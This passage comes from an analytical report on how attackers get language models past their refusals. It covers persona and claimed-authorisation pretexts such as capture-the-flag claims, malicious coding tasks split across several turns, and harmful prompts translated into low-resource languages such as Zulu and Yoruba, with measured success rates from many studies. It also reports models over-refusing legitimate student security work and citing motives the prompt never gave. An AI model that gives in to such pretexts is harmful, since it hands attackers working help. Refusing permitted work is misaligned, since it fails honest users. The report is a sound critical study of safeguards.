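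Neither Google nor Anthropic attributes a successful pretext in these cases to the language of the prompts. Anthropic's 2026 report identifies several operators as Russian, French or Chinese speakers, but they may not have written their prompts in those languages. TrendAI reports that bandcampro wrote in Russian, but Gemini also refused him in Russian, and there is no English comparison. The providers' silence is weak evidence that language didn't matter, since they may not have investigated it.

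### Why the cases give no success rate

Providers can only publish the cases they detect, and they choose which of those to write about. If 1,000 attackers claim to be students, a provider could discover and describe two successes whether ten or 900 of them got help. To calculate a success rate, readers would also need to know how many attempts failed and how many succeeded unnoticed.

The two omissions bias the record in opposite directions. An attacker who gives up after a refusal makes an uninteresting case study, so published cases probably understate how often models refuse. But an attacker who gets one useful answer and never returns may go unnoticed, which hides successes. There's no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

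How attackers are discovered also affects which methods appear in the record. GTG-1002 drew attention through sustained activity, and TEMP.Zagros revealed the details of its own server. Short, careful misuse should be harder to find, and so should misuse through stolen access. For example, Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys.

Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had identified. That is a sensible way to warn other defenders, but it makes the cases a poor sample, because a new disguise is more likely to be included than an old one, even if the old one is more common.

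In The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026), Steve Miller, Google's AI threat lead, says that attempts to bypass its safeguards "are not always successful" and that Gemini is getting better at recognising persona-based tricks. He gives no figures for either claim. Google would struggle to produce them even from its own logs, because it would first have to work out which users claiming to be students or contestants were lying.

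## Why does a claimed role change a model's answer?

Gemini refused to help a hacker, then helped when the same hacker claimed to be a capture-the-flag contestant. It may have made a sensible judgement from false information, since contestants do need to find vulnerabilities and Gemini could not check the claim. Or its safety training may have failed, perhaps because, with the new wording, its training to follow instructions outweighed its training to refuse. Better information about users would help in the first case, but a model that recognises a harmful request and helps anyway needs better training.

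The two explanations also make different predictions. If a model is drawing reasonable inferences, a claim about the user should matter most for dual-use requests, and the claim should stop working once other details contradict it. Giving the model a character to play should hardly matter, because that reveals very little about who is asking or why. If other training is outweighing the training to refuse, a character could weaken refusals even though the model has learned nothing new about the user.

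### What a claim of authorisation is worth

The context a user gives should often change a model's answer to a dual-use request, even though the model usually cannot verify it. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code to test the site's login system. Claude Code refused, partly because it could not verify that Wikipedia had authorised the work. Refusing was right if the user was an impostor, but an agent that always refused such requests would be of little use to real testers.

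How much weight a model should give an unverifiable claim depends on how often honest and dishonest users make it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives 10,000 requests for help with SQL injection tests, of which 50 are malicious, and that 90% of each group claim authorisation. The claim then appears in 45 malicious requests and 8,955 honest ones. Of the requests that include it, 0.5% are malicious, the same share as in all 10,000, so the claim doesn't help distinguish malicious requests from honest ones.

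Suppose 40% of the attackers also ask to hide their traces, but only 0.1% of the honest users do. That gives 20 malicious requests and about 10 honest ones, so about 67% of these requests are malicious.

| Requests | Malicious | Honest | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Claiming authorisation | 45 | 8,955 | 0.5% |
| Asking to hide traces | 20 | About 10 | About 67% |

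Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, explains the difference. The odds that a request is malicious start at 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. Each new feature multiplies those odds by its rate among attackers divided by its rate among honest users. Both groups claim authorisation 90% of the time, so the claim multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged. Attackers ask to hide traces 40% of the time and honest users 0.1%, so that request multiplies the odds by 400, to about 2 to 1. Adding a claim of authorisation to a request to hide traces doesn't lower those odds, provided the two features are independent within each group. Claude's objection to deleting logs in the Mexican breach fits this reasoning.

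A true claim of authorisation can even count against the person making it. If 0.5% of users were attackers, and 90% of attackers claimed authorisation compared with 10% of honest users, about 4.3% of the people making the claim would be attackers. A model trained on many fake claims might reasonably come to treat real ones as a warning sign.

In practice, the model does not have these rates. Linder and colleagues treat a request's rarity among honest users as only a weak sign of malice, because honest users also have unusual jobs to do. Even in the invented example, refusing everyone who asks to hide traces would turn away about 10 honest users to stop 20 attackers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attackers could do with the answer.

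### Competing objectives

The second explanation, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), is that a model's training objectives can conflict. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These objectives usually agree because most requests are harmless, but with some prompts, refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or writing something very unlikely to come next. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. They distinguish it from mismatched generalisation, which is more relevant to language switching and occurs when safety training fails to cover inputs that the model can otherwise understand.

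Role-play can create this conflict in two ways. First, the model is trained to follow instructions, including instructions to play a character. Second, it is trained to predict text, and it writes its answer a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Once it has begun to answer as the character, it is much more likely to continue than to break off and refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked plainly, 25% when the researchers added instructions about how to word the reply, and none when they reversed the meaning of those instructions. A reasonable inference about the user can't easily explain these differences, because the harmful requests stayed the same and the instructions contained no information about the user.

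Wei and colleagues found that role-play worked much better on some models than on others. One popular role-play prompt got answers to 97% of the harmful requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% from GPT-4 and none from Claude v1.3. They write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, but their results table shows one succeeding on 9% of the prompts. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless control request when it came with the role-play prompts, so it may have learned to refuse the format rather than to recognise harm.

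Developers replaced these models long ago, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the explanation may still apply. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve the problem, because the conflict is built into their training. For example, the training objective for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, rewarded good behaviour but also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original text predictions. Safety training can still work despite such a trade-off. GPT-4 resisted role-play better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude resisted it almost completely, though it remained vulnerable to other methods.

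The competing-objectives explanation also remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could only observe the models from outside, and they called their confirmation indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called the explanation a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for jailbreaks were not sufficiently understood.

Some later papers apply the idea of competing objectives so broadly that it includes reasonable inference. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for instance, classifies claims such as "for research" this way. But such a claim gives the model information, possibly false, about the user's purpose, so the answer may change because the model accepted the claim as true. A persona is a cleaner test because it gives the model much less to accept as true.

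*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested whether models would disclose that they were AI when questioned about the source of their expertise. They did so in at least 99.8% of responses when they had no persona or an explicit AI identity, but in only 36.2% when they were given professional personas. The profession also mattered, with some models' disclosure rates differing by 55 to 69 percentage points between a financial adviser and a neurosurgeon. This is good evidence that a role can stop a model from doing something it otherwise does almost every time. But it doesn't show that a role can stop a model from refusing requests, since admitting to being an AI and declining to write attack code may depend on quite different training.

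*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) measured how often eight models refused requests to carry out scientific misconduct, compared with questions about whether the same act was acceptable. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% when the researchers changed the request into a question. If models recognise misconduct but often help when told to commit it, competing objectives are a plausible explanation. However, saying that fraud is unacceptable is also the most helpful answer when a user asks whether it is acceptable, so some of the increase may come from what the study counted as a refusal.

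### Experiments on claimed authorisation

The ideal experiment would send the same set of security requests, both malicious and honest, to current models with and without a claim of authorisation. A second version would vary the model's persona in the same way. None of the studies below does all of this, but several do part of it.

The closest evidence comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which tested three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) on 2,390 prompts. The prompts came from students defending computer systems in a US competition, so all the requests were legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that signalled authorisation, for example by mentioning the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. This comparison alone does not show that the claims caused the extra refusals, because students may have been more likely to explain themselves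 when their requests sounded dangerous.

The researchers therefore rewrote prompts to remove the signs of authorisation while keeping the technical task. Refusals on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which closes most of the gap. So the claims probably caused some of the refusals. But the study's overall refusal rate implies that only about 140 prompts contained such a claim, so refusals would have fallen from about 30 to about 19. The paper also describes rewriting prompts that models had refused, and they might have answered some of these on a second attempt without any rewriting. The automated refusal count was also too high. In a sample of 200 responses, it classified 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classified 35%.

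The paper suggests that the effect may occur because a justification signals that the request is sensitive, or because the model has learned to associate such justifications with jailbreaks. That association would be reasonable if attackers claimed authorisation much more often than honest users did, as in the second version of the invented example. It would still be unhelpful to the students, who were telling the truth.

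*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found the opposite effect on harmful material. It tested nine models as monitors that decide whether to approve an item, and added an unsupported claim of authorisation. Average approval of harmful items rose from 15.6% to 29.8% on one safety benchmark and from 53.0% to 73.5% on another, with an increase for every monitor. The monitors' task differs from answering a user's request for code, and the benchmarks were not specific to security. A claim also had more room to help here than in the student competition, where the models already answered nearly nine in ten requests that lacked one. The two findings are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that claims may help some harmful requests while hurting some honest ones.

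Linder and colleagues report a smaller comparison that tested two preambles with the same request, which involved collecting credentials from cloud storage and clearing the logs. One preamble apparently stated malicious intent openly. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. This shows that stated intent can decide the outcome even when the request includes a strong warning sign. But the comparison used only one pair of prompts, and refusing somebody who admits to malice is different from believing somebody who claims permission.

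Tests that always include the claimed role give weaker evidence. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) described the task as authorised penetration testing to models from four providers and recorded no refusals in 400 runs. The paper calls this the strongest direct support its researchers know of for competing objectives, but every run used that description, so the result can't show whether the models would have refused without it. The reasonable-inference explanation predicts the same result, since a model that believes it is doing an authorised test has no reason to refuse.

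Jones and colleagues tested agents built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 web-security tasks, with five attempts at each task. When the tasks appeared within real websites from sectors such as government and healthcare, six of the eight models refused no more than 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused in this setting, but it refused every task in a simpler test that showed dummy pages at real web addresses. The two settings differed in too many ways to attribute this difference to a claim of authorisation.

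The researchers also asked the models why they had complied. In a third set of tests, which asked only for reconnaissance and a plan, the models most often cited the scope and rules set out in the prompt. Three models, which the paper describes as weaker, also cited the security researcher persona. These explanations are weak evidence about the effect of personas, because 69% of them cited a defensive purpose that the prompt had never mentioned. The models may have inferred that purpose when they complied, or invented it when questioned.

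The evidence that claims and roles can change a model's answers is better than the evidence about why. The wording experiment by Wei and colleagues is hard to explain without some conflict between objectives, at least in the GPT-4 of 2023. For claims of authorisation, both explanations remain plausible, and both could affect a model at once.

### Malicious requests spread over several turns

Attackers can also split a malicious task into parts, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to test whether models detect malicious coding tasks that emerge gradually. It covers 13 categories of malicious software, including ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). The researchers used language models to write single malicious requests, disguised versions of them, and 3,601 conversations that divided a task into as many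 as five steps. The early steps could look harmless, but the purpose became clearer as the conversation continued.

Average rejection rates ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% for the proprietary models and from 2.5% to 49.0% for the open ones. Rejection rates were much lower for conversations than for single prompts, falling by 45.0 percentage points for GPT-4o, 37.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and 54.1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model for programming. This suggests that the models tended to respond to each request based on how it looked on its own.

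The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns, because the conversations also used randomly selected jailbreak strategies. It doesn't isolate the effect of a claimed role either. These models all came out in early 2025 or before, so the specific rates are out of date.

Zhou and colleagues also showed that training could help. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on examples from the benchmark raised its average rejection rate from 49.0% to 79.8%, while its score on ordinary programming tests barely changed, falling from 80.1% to 79.3%. But those tests measure general coding ability, so they would not show whether the model had started refusing legitimate security work.

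A more recent study, *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), found the reverse effect. The researchers put real questions from a security forum to eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 75 of these questions, the models complied fully 74.2% of the time when asked directly, but only 57.2% of the time at the end of a conversation that had worked through the task in steps. Compliance fell for six of the eight models and rose for two.

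Newer models may be better at following where a conversation is heading, but the tests also differed. Yang and colleagues included the original question in full in their conversations, so the models could see the whole task. In *MoCHA*, the purpose was meant to emerge gradually. The final message in the newer study also asked for another proof of concept (working code that demonstrates a flaw), which may have been more demanding than some of the original questions.

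Some evidence suggests that the models were using the earlier conversation. Among responses that changed from full compliance to refusal, 54.3% referred to earlier parts of it, compared with 4.7% of those that still complied. But compliance also fell on the harmless questions, from 199 of 200 responses to 180, so the models had become more cautious generally, not just better at recognising attackers.

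### Why long sessions are harder to judge

In a long session, the evidence of malice may be scattered across many messages, each with an innocent explanation. Suppose four features appear in different messages, and each is three times as common among attackers as among honest users. Starting from the 0.5% in the earlier example, any one of them raises the chance of malice only to about 1.5%. If they are independent within each group, all four together raise it to about 29%. A model that assesses each message separately would never estimate the chance at more than about 1.5%. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own framework, which scores one prompt at a time, and recommend additional controls that work across prompts.

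A model's own earlier answers can also mislead it. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave models the same 50 ambiguous requests after conversations in which the assistant appeared to have already refused or accepted. Full compliance was 57.8% after an apparent refusal and 81.0% after an apparent acceptance, compared with 75.3% when they asked directly. A smaller repeat confirmed that earlier refusals lowered compliance, but not that earlier acceptances raised it above the direct rate. An earlier answer shouldn't matter this much, because it adds no information about whether the user has permission, and if it was wrong, staying consistent with it repeats the mistake.

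Agents have an advantage over chatbots here because they can examine the target themselves. Jones and colleagues argue that an agent should do this before deciding whether to refuse, rather than rely only on what the user says. But an agent also has to act on what it finds. In the tests that asked for reconnaissance and a plan, most models usually recognised, when the researchers asked, that the target was a real public website, yet they almost always carried on. In the tests on realistic pages within real websites, agents examined the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

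Long sessions also give honest users more opportunities to look suspicious. If each step of a legitimate penetration test had a 0.1% chance of resembling an attacker's behaviour, about 39% of 500-step tests would do so at least once, assuming the steps were independent. An agent that stopped at the first warning sign would interrupt many legitimate jobs, while one that ignored isolated signs could miss when an attacker's story stopped making sense.

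## How much weaker are refusals outside English?

Researchers measure the effect of language by sending a model the same harmful requests in English and other languages and comparing how many it refuses. In tests on older and smaller models, refusals were far weaker in languages such as Zulu and Yoruba than in English, but only slightly weaker in languages such as Italian. A likely reason is that developers have much more training text in Italian than in Zulu.

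*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in training. A language is high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%.

### Two studies from 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into 12 languages. They sent each version to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. Human reviewers then judged whether GPT-4 had engaged with the request, refused it or given an unclear reply.

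GPT-4 engaged with about 1% of the instructions in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The rates were much lower in languages with more training text, ranging from 2% to 13% in the four languages the researchers classed as mid-resource and from 0.6% to 6.5% in the four high-resource ones. Italian had the lowest rate, slightly below English. The study did not include Spanish.

The best-known figure from "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4" is 79%, the share of instructions that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of four low-resource languages. That is a fair estimate of what an attacker could get by trying all four, but the average for a single language was only about 35%. For the four high-resource languages, the combined figure was 11%, and none reached 7% alone.

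Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same version of GPT-4. They had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, so poor machine translation can't explain their results. They also used GPT-4 to judge the responses, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human reviewers in a smaller trial.

| Prompt language | Unsafe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unsafe answers, GPT-4 |
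|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% |

GPT-4's rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages is far lower in Deng and colleagues' study than the 35% average in Yong and colleagues' study, probably in large part because the languages were different. Both studies included Bengali, where GPT-4 gave harmful answers to nearly the same share of prompts, 12.7% in one and 13.3% in the other. But Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues class it as mid-resource. An average for low-resource languages therefore depends heavily on which languages a study puts in that group.

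Deng and colleagues also report much higher rates from a second test, which added an English jailbreak prompt to every request. Across the nine languages, the rates averaged 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 41% for GPT-4. The jailbreak prompt alone raised the English rates to 72% and 28%, so changing the language added only about 9 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12 for GPT-4.

Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. The two studies are still good evidence that safety training concentrated on English did not fully carry over to other languages, but their percentages should not be used to describe current models.

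### Minionese

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, July 2026) introduced a broader benchmark, built from 385 harmful AdvBench prompts, each paired with a harmless twin. GPT-5.4 produced the twins by replacing the harmful phrases with benign ones. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence against a group became a request for a letter encouraging peace and support. Human reviewers checked that each twin kept the structure and length of the original, so that these features would not reveal which prompt was harmful.

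The researchers then used Google Translate to produce versions in 18 languages, which they divided into four tiers by how much training text is available.

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (high-resource) | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 (mid-high) | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 (mid-low) | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 (low-resource) | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

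Besides plain translation, the benchmark alters prompts in three other ways, by changing their wording, script or mix of languages. It contains 55,440 prompts, including the harmless twins.

Ifebi and colleagues tested three open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. Each has 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, which makes them small by current standards. The researchers translated the replies back into English and had another model, WildGuard, decide whether each was a refusal. They define the attack success rate as follows:

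Attack success rate = harmful prompts that the model did not refuse ÷ all harmful prompts

When harmful prompts were simply translated, the average rate at which Llama failed to refuse them rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. The rate was 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Across the five Tier 4 languages, the averages were nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya, although the models are similar in size.

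The amount of training text doesn't fully predict the results. Swahili is only in Tier 3, but its rates were 96% for Qwen and 95% for Aya, well above either model's Tier 4 average. Llama's Tier 4 average implies that its rates for Guaraní and Javanese averaged only about 50%, far below its rates for the other three languages in that tier. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that a language's tier is an imperfect guide to its risk.

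The sharpest change is between Tiers 2 and 3. The paper shows this by reporting how often each model was in a mainly refusing mode, combining results for plain translation and the other alterations.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya | 75% | 75% | 31% |

These percentages appear to be shares of test conditions, not of prompts. Tier 3 has 16 conditions (four languages, each in four versions), and five of 16 is 31%. The other percentages also correspond to whole numbers of conditions.

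Refusals barely changed between Tier 1 and Tier 2, and Qwen refused slightly more often in Tier 2, so this evidence counts against dividing languages into English and everything else.

### Do the averages agree?

Some of *Minionese*'s summary figures are hard to reconcile with its detailed results. Llama's rate for plain translation into Hindi was only 15%, although Hindi is in one of the two tiers that supposedly exceed 70%. If Tier 3 alone averaged over 70%, Turkish, Indonesian and Swahili would have to average more than 88%. That is possible, but "over 70%" may instead be the average across all nine languages in Tiers 3 and 4, in which case those three would need to average only about 72%. Either way, the figure does not mean that Llama answers most harmful prompts in every language outside the top two tiers.

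The figures for Aya are harder to explain. Its average compliance with plain translations in Tier 4 was about 35%, yet the paper also reports Aya "reaching 95% comply by Tier 4". The 95% is again probably a count of conditions, 19 out of 20. At least four of those 19 would have to be plain translations, and with an average of 35%, Aya must have refused most of the prompts in at least one of them. Both figures can be right only if the paper counts some mostly refused conditions as compliance. Quoting 95% as the share of prompts Aya answered would badly overstate the problem.

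These discrepancies don't overturn the main finding, because Llama's rates in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic are far too high to be rounding errors. But the results for individual languages are more reliable than the tier summaries.

### Useless answers that count as successes

A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. Yong and colleagues counted unclear replies separately in 2023, so their results show how much this can matter. A test that looked only for refusals could count unclear replies as successes, so the last column below adds the two together.

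| Language | GPT-4 engaged | Unclear | Refused | All non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 29.8% | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 11.7% | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 66.5% | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 65.8% | 18.3% | 81.7% |

Counting every non-refusal would raise the rate in Guarani from 16% to 82% but leave the English rate unchanged. It therefore exaggerates the gap between English and languages that a model understands poorly.

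GPT-4 often responded to Hmong and Guarani prompts by identifying the language or translating the request into English. In other replies to prompts in low-resource languages, it repeated itself or explained what a virus was instead of helping to release one. It also misread requests, taking "script" in a hacking request to mean the script of a play. When it did address the request, its answers were less detailed than its answers to an English jailbreak prompt.

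Before calculating their rates, Ifebi and colleagues tried to remove incoherent replies by filtering out any that were in an unexpected language, contained malformed text or were shorter than 20 characters. Nearly every reply passed, which they take as confirmation that the high rates reflect real safety failures. But the filter checks only a reply's form, so a fluent discussion of the wrong subject or an English translation of the request would also pass.

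Llama's 100% in Yoruba is therefore better read as a sign that it never refused than as a sign that all its answers were harmful. The model may not have understood many of the prompts, and the paper's analysis of activations suggests that the three models struggle to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Yoruba.

### Translation and judging

A bad translation can raise or lower the measured success rate. If it makes a request unintelligible, the model can't give a harmful answer. If it removes the harmful part, the model may answer an innocent question, and a test that counts non-refusals will record a successful jailbreak.

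Deng and colleagues compared machine and human translations of the same prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found similar average rates, 11.2% and 10.2%. But those averages cover languages such as Chinese and Italian as well as Javanese, so the similarity may not hold for all the languages in Minionese's lowest tier, for which machine translation could be worse.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, used Google Translate to translate prompts into four African languages (Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu) and back into English. Word overlap with the original prompts, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for Afrikaans but only 0.48 for Xhosa. Better translations were also associated with more successful jailbreaks in multi-turn conversations.

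Marx and Dunaiski then had native speakers correct the opening prompts and continue the conversations themselves. The average rate of harmful responses rose from 60% to 76%. They interpret this as evidence that translation quality is critical, but the rate also rose in English, which needed no translation.

| Language | Automated conversations | Conversations led by people | Increase (percentage points) |
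|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

The increase in English was larger than in Zulu or Xhosa, so much of the improvement may have come from people adapting to the model's replies. The human testers also tried only three of the seven models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in the automated tests. Translation quality probably matters, but this experiment can't show how much.

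Judges are another source of error. WildGuard is less reliable outside English, so Ifebi and colleagues translated replies back into English before using it. They acknowledge that these translations are worse for the languages with the least text and could bias the Tier 4 results. Human reviewers agreed with all of WildGuard's verdicts in a random sample. This is reassuring about the judge, but if the reviewers read the same English translations, they could not have noticed a refusal that was lost in translation.

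### Independent tests of commercial models

The rates for Llama, Qwen and Aya can't be assumed to apply to frontier models, the most advanced commercial systems. Ifebi and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models, and commercial providers often add other protections.

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. They published in May 2026, but the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were already old by then. For the single-turn test, which judged each model's reply to a single message, they used prompts from the set compiled by Deng and colleagues.

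Translating the prompts was rarely enough to get harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski judged the replies by hand and counted irrelevant or nonsensical ones separately, so these figures overstate harmful answers less than a count of all non-refusals would.

Language affected how often the models gave harmful, harmless or irrelevant replies. But when harmful replies were compared with all the others, the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Every model gave harmful replies least often in English, so there may still be a small gap that the test was too small to establish. It used only 47 prompts, chosen because they had translated well.

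Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with an 83.49% rate of unsafe answers for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili, which they attribute to the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues. That figure evidently comes from the study's test that added a jailbreak prompt to the translated requests. In the test of translation alone, the model averaged 14.9% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, with 28.3% in Bengali, so its Swahili rate could not have exceeded about 16.5% even if it had given no unsafe answers in Javanese. Refusals may well have improved since 2023, but by much less than this comparison suggests.

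The automated multi-turn conversations produced much higher rates of harmful responses, and in them English was no safer than the African languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave harmful responses in 52.7% of English conversations and 41.8% of Swahili ones. GPT-4o-mini reached 83.6% in English and 78.2% in Afrikaans. Xhosa and Zulu had lower rates, but also more gibberish and unrelated replies, so their lower rates aren't evidence of stronger safeguards.

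The choice of prompts may also have raised the English rates, because the researchers took conversations from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded and translated them from English. A fairer comparison would also include conversations developed from the start in each of the other languages.

### What developers report about current models

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The figures are self-reported, and the main tests of harmful requests often use only a single prompt and reply.

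*Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most direct information about how language affects refusals. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of single-turn requests that violated Anthropic's policies, and this rate differed little across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Subject matter had a much larger effect. The model failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal and controlled substances, while Claude Opus 4.6 failed on less than 5%.

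This result is encouraging for those seven languages, but it leaves out the languages with the worst results in other studies. Six of the seven are in Minionese's top two tiers, where even the small open models mostly refused. The seventh, Hindi, is in Tier 3, but Llama's rate for plain translation into Hindi was only 15%. Spanish is also not among the seven.

Anthropic has not tested the same languages for every model. It ran the single-turn tests in the *Claude 4 1 System Card* only in English, so the 98.76% harmless response rate reported there does not measure how the model responds in other languages.

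Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 combines languages in some of its results. For example, it reports a harmless response rate of 96.89% across all tested languages for requests that could encourage disordered eating. A combined rate can be high even when a model does much worse in one language. If a model responded harmlessly to 99% of requests in six languages but only 85% in a seventh, with the same number of requests in each, its overall rate would still be 97%.

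The Opus 5 card also includes a test closer to the attacks in this report. Anthropic gave Claude Code 61 malicious requests, including requests for malware, and ran each one ten times. Without the additional safeguards that Anthropic may use for its customers, Opus 5 refused 89% of the time. It also helped with 99.82% of permitted security requests, such as testing websites for vulnerabilities. The test did not compare languages, so it can't show whether malicious coding requests are more likely to succeed in Spanish or Zulu than in English.

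Newer models don't always refuse more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In the agent tests, which again left out the safeguards added in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Progress since 2023 is therefore not enough reason to assume the remaining gaps between languages have closed. Checking this would require developers to publish separate results for each language, including low-resource ones, and to test longer sessions as well as single messages.

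## Why do refusals fail when the language changes?

A model learns languages from a vast collection of text, much of it from the web, and later learns to refuse from a far smaller set of examples assembled by its developer. If few of those examples are in Zulu, the model may understand a harmful request in Zulu without having learned to decline it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

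This fits the weak refusals in low-resource languages, but it doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the model, or why safety training in English carries over to Italian so much better than to Yoruba. Researchers have investigated by varying the languages in the safety data and by studying models' activations.

### The languages of safety training

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani note in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) that 113 of 144 safety datasets in a 2025 survey by Röttger and colleagues were only in English. This figure counts datasets, not training examples, and AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the mix behind commercial models could be different. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) still describe safety training as heavily focused on English and the open multilingual datasets as often small.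 They built a collection covering 60 languages and found that, for several models, attacks that failed in English succeeded once translated.

The text that models learn languages from is also mostly English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix by having each model generate 100,000 sequences and counting the languages, assuming that a model's output reflects its training text. The estimated share of English was much higher than in Common Crawl. Both stages of training therefore favour English, and the mismatch probably comes from their difference in scale. A model can learn a language that makes up a tiny share of trillions of words, but a few thousand safety examples may include none in that language.

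Krasnodębska and colleagues directly tested how the mix of languages in training data affects refusals. They took two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that others had altered to stop them refusing. They retrained the models on harmful questions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and rewarded the refusal over the harmful answer. One version used examples only in English, and another used equal numbers of examples in each of 12 European languages. The table shows how often the retrained models gave harmful answers.

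| Safety examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The lower-resource languages here are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text available than Zulu or Yoruba.

The larger model behaved as mismatched generalisation predicts. After training in English alone, it gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian questions, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The smaller model showed the opposite pattern in the lower-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mix produced the lowest rates of harmful answers for both models, but in their results table it had the highest overall average of the four mixes tried on the smaller model.

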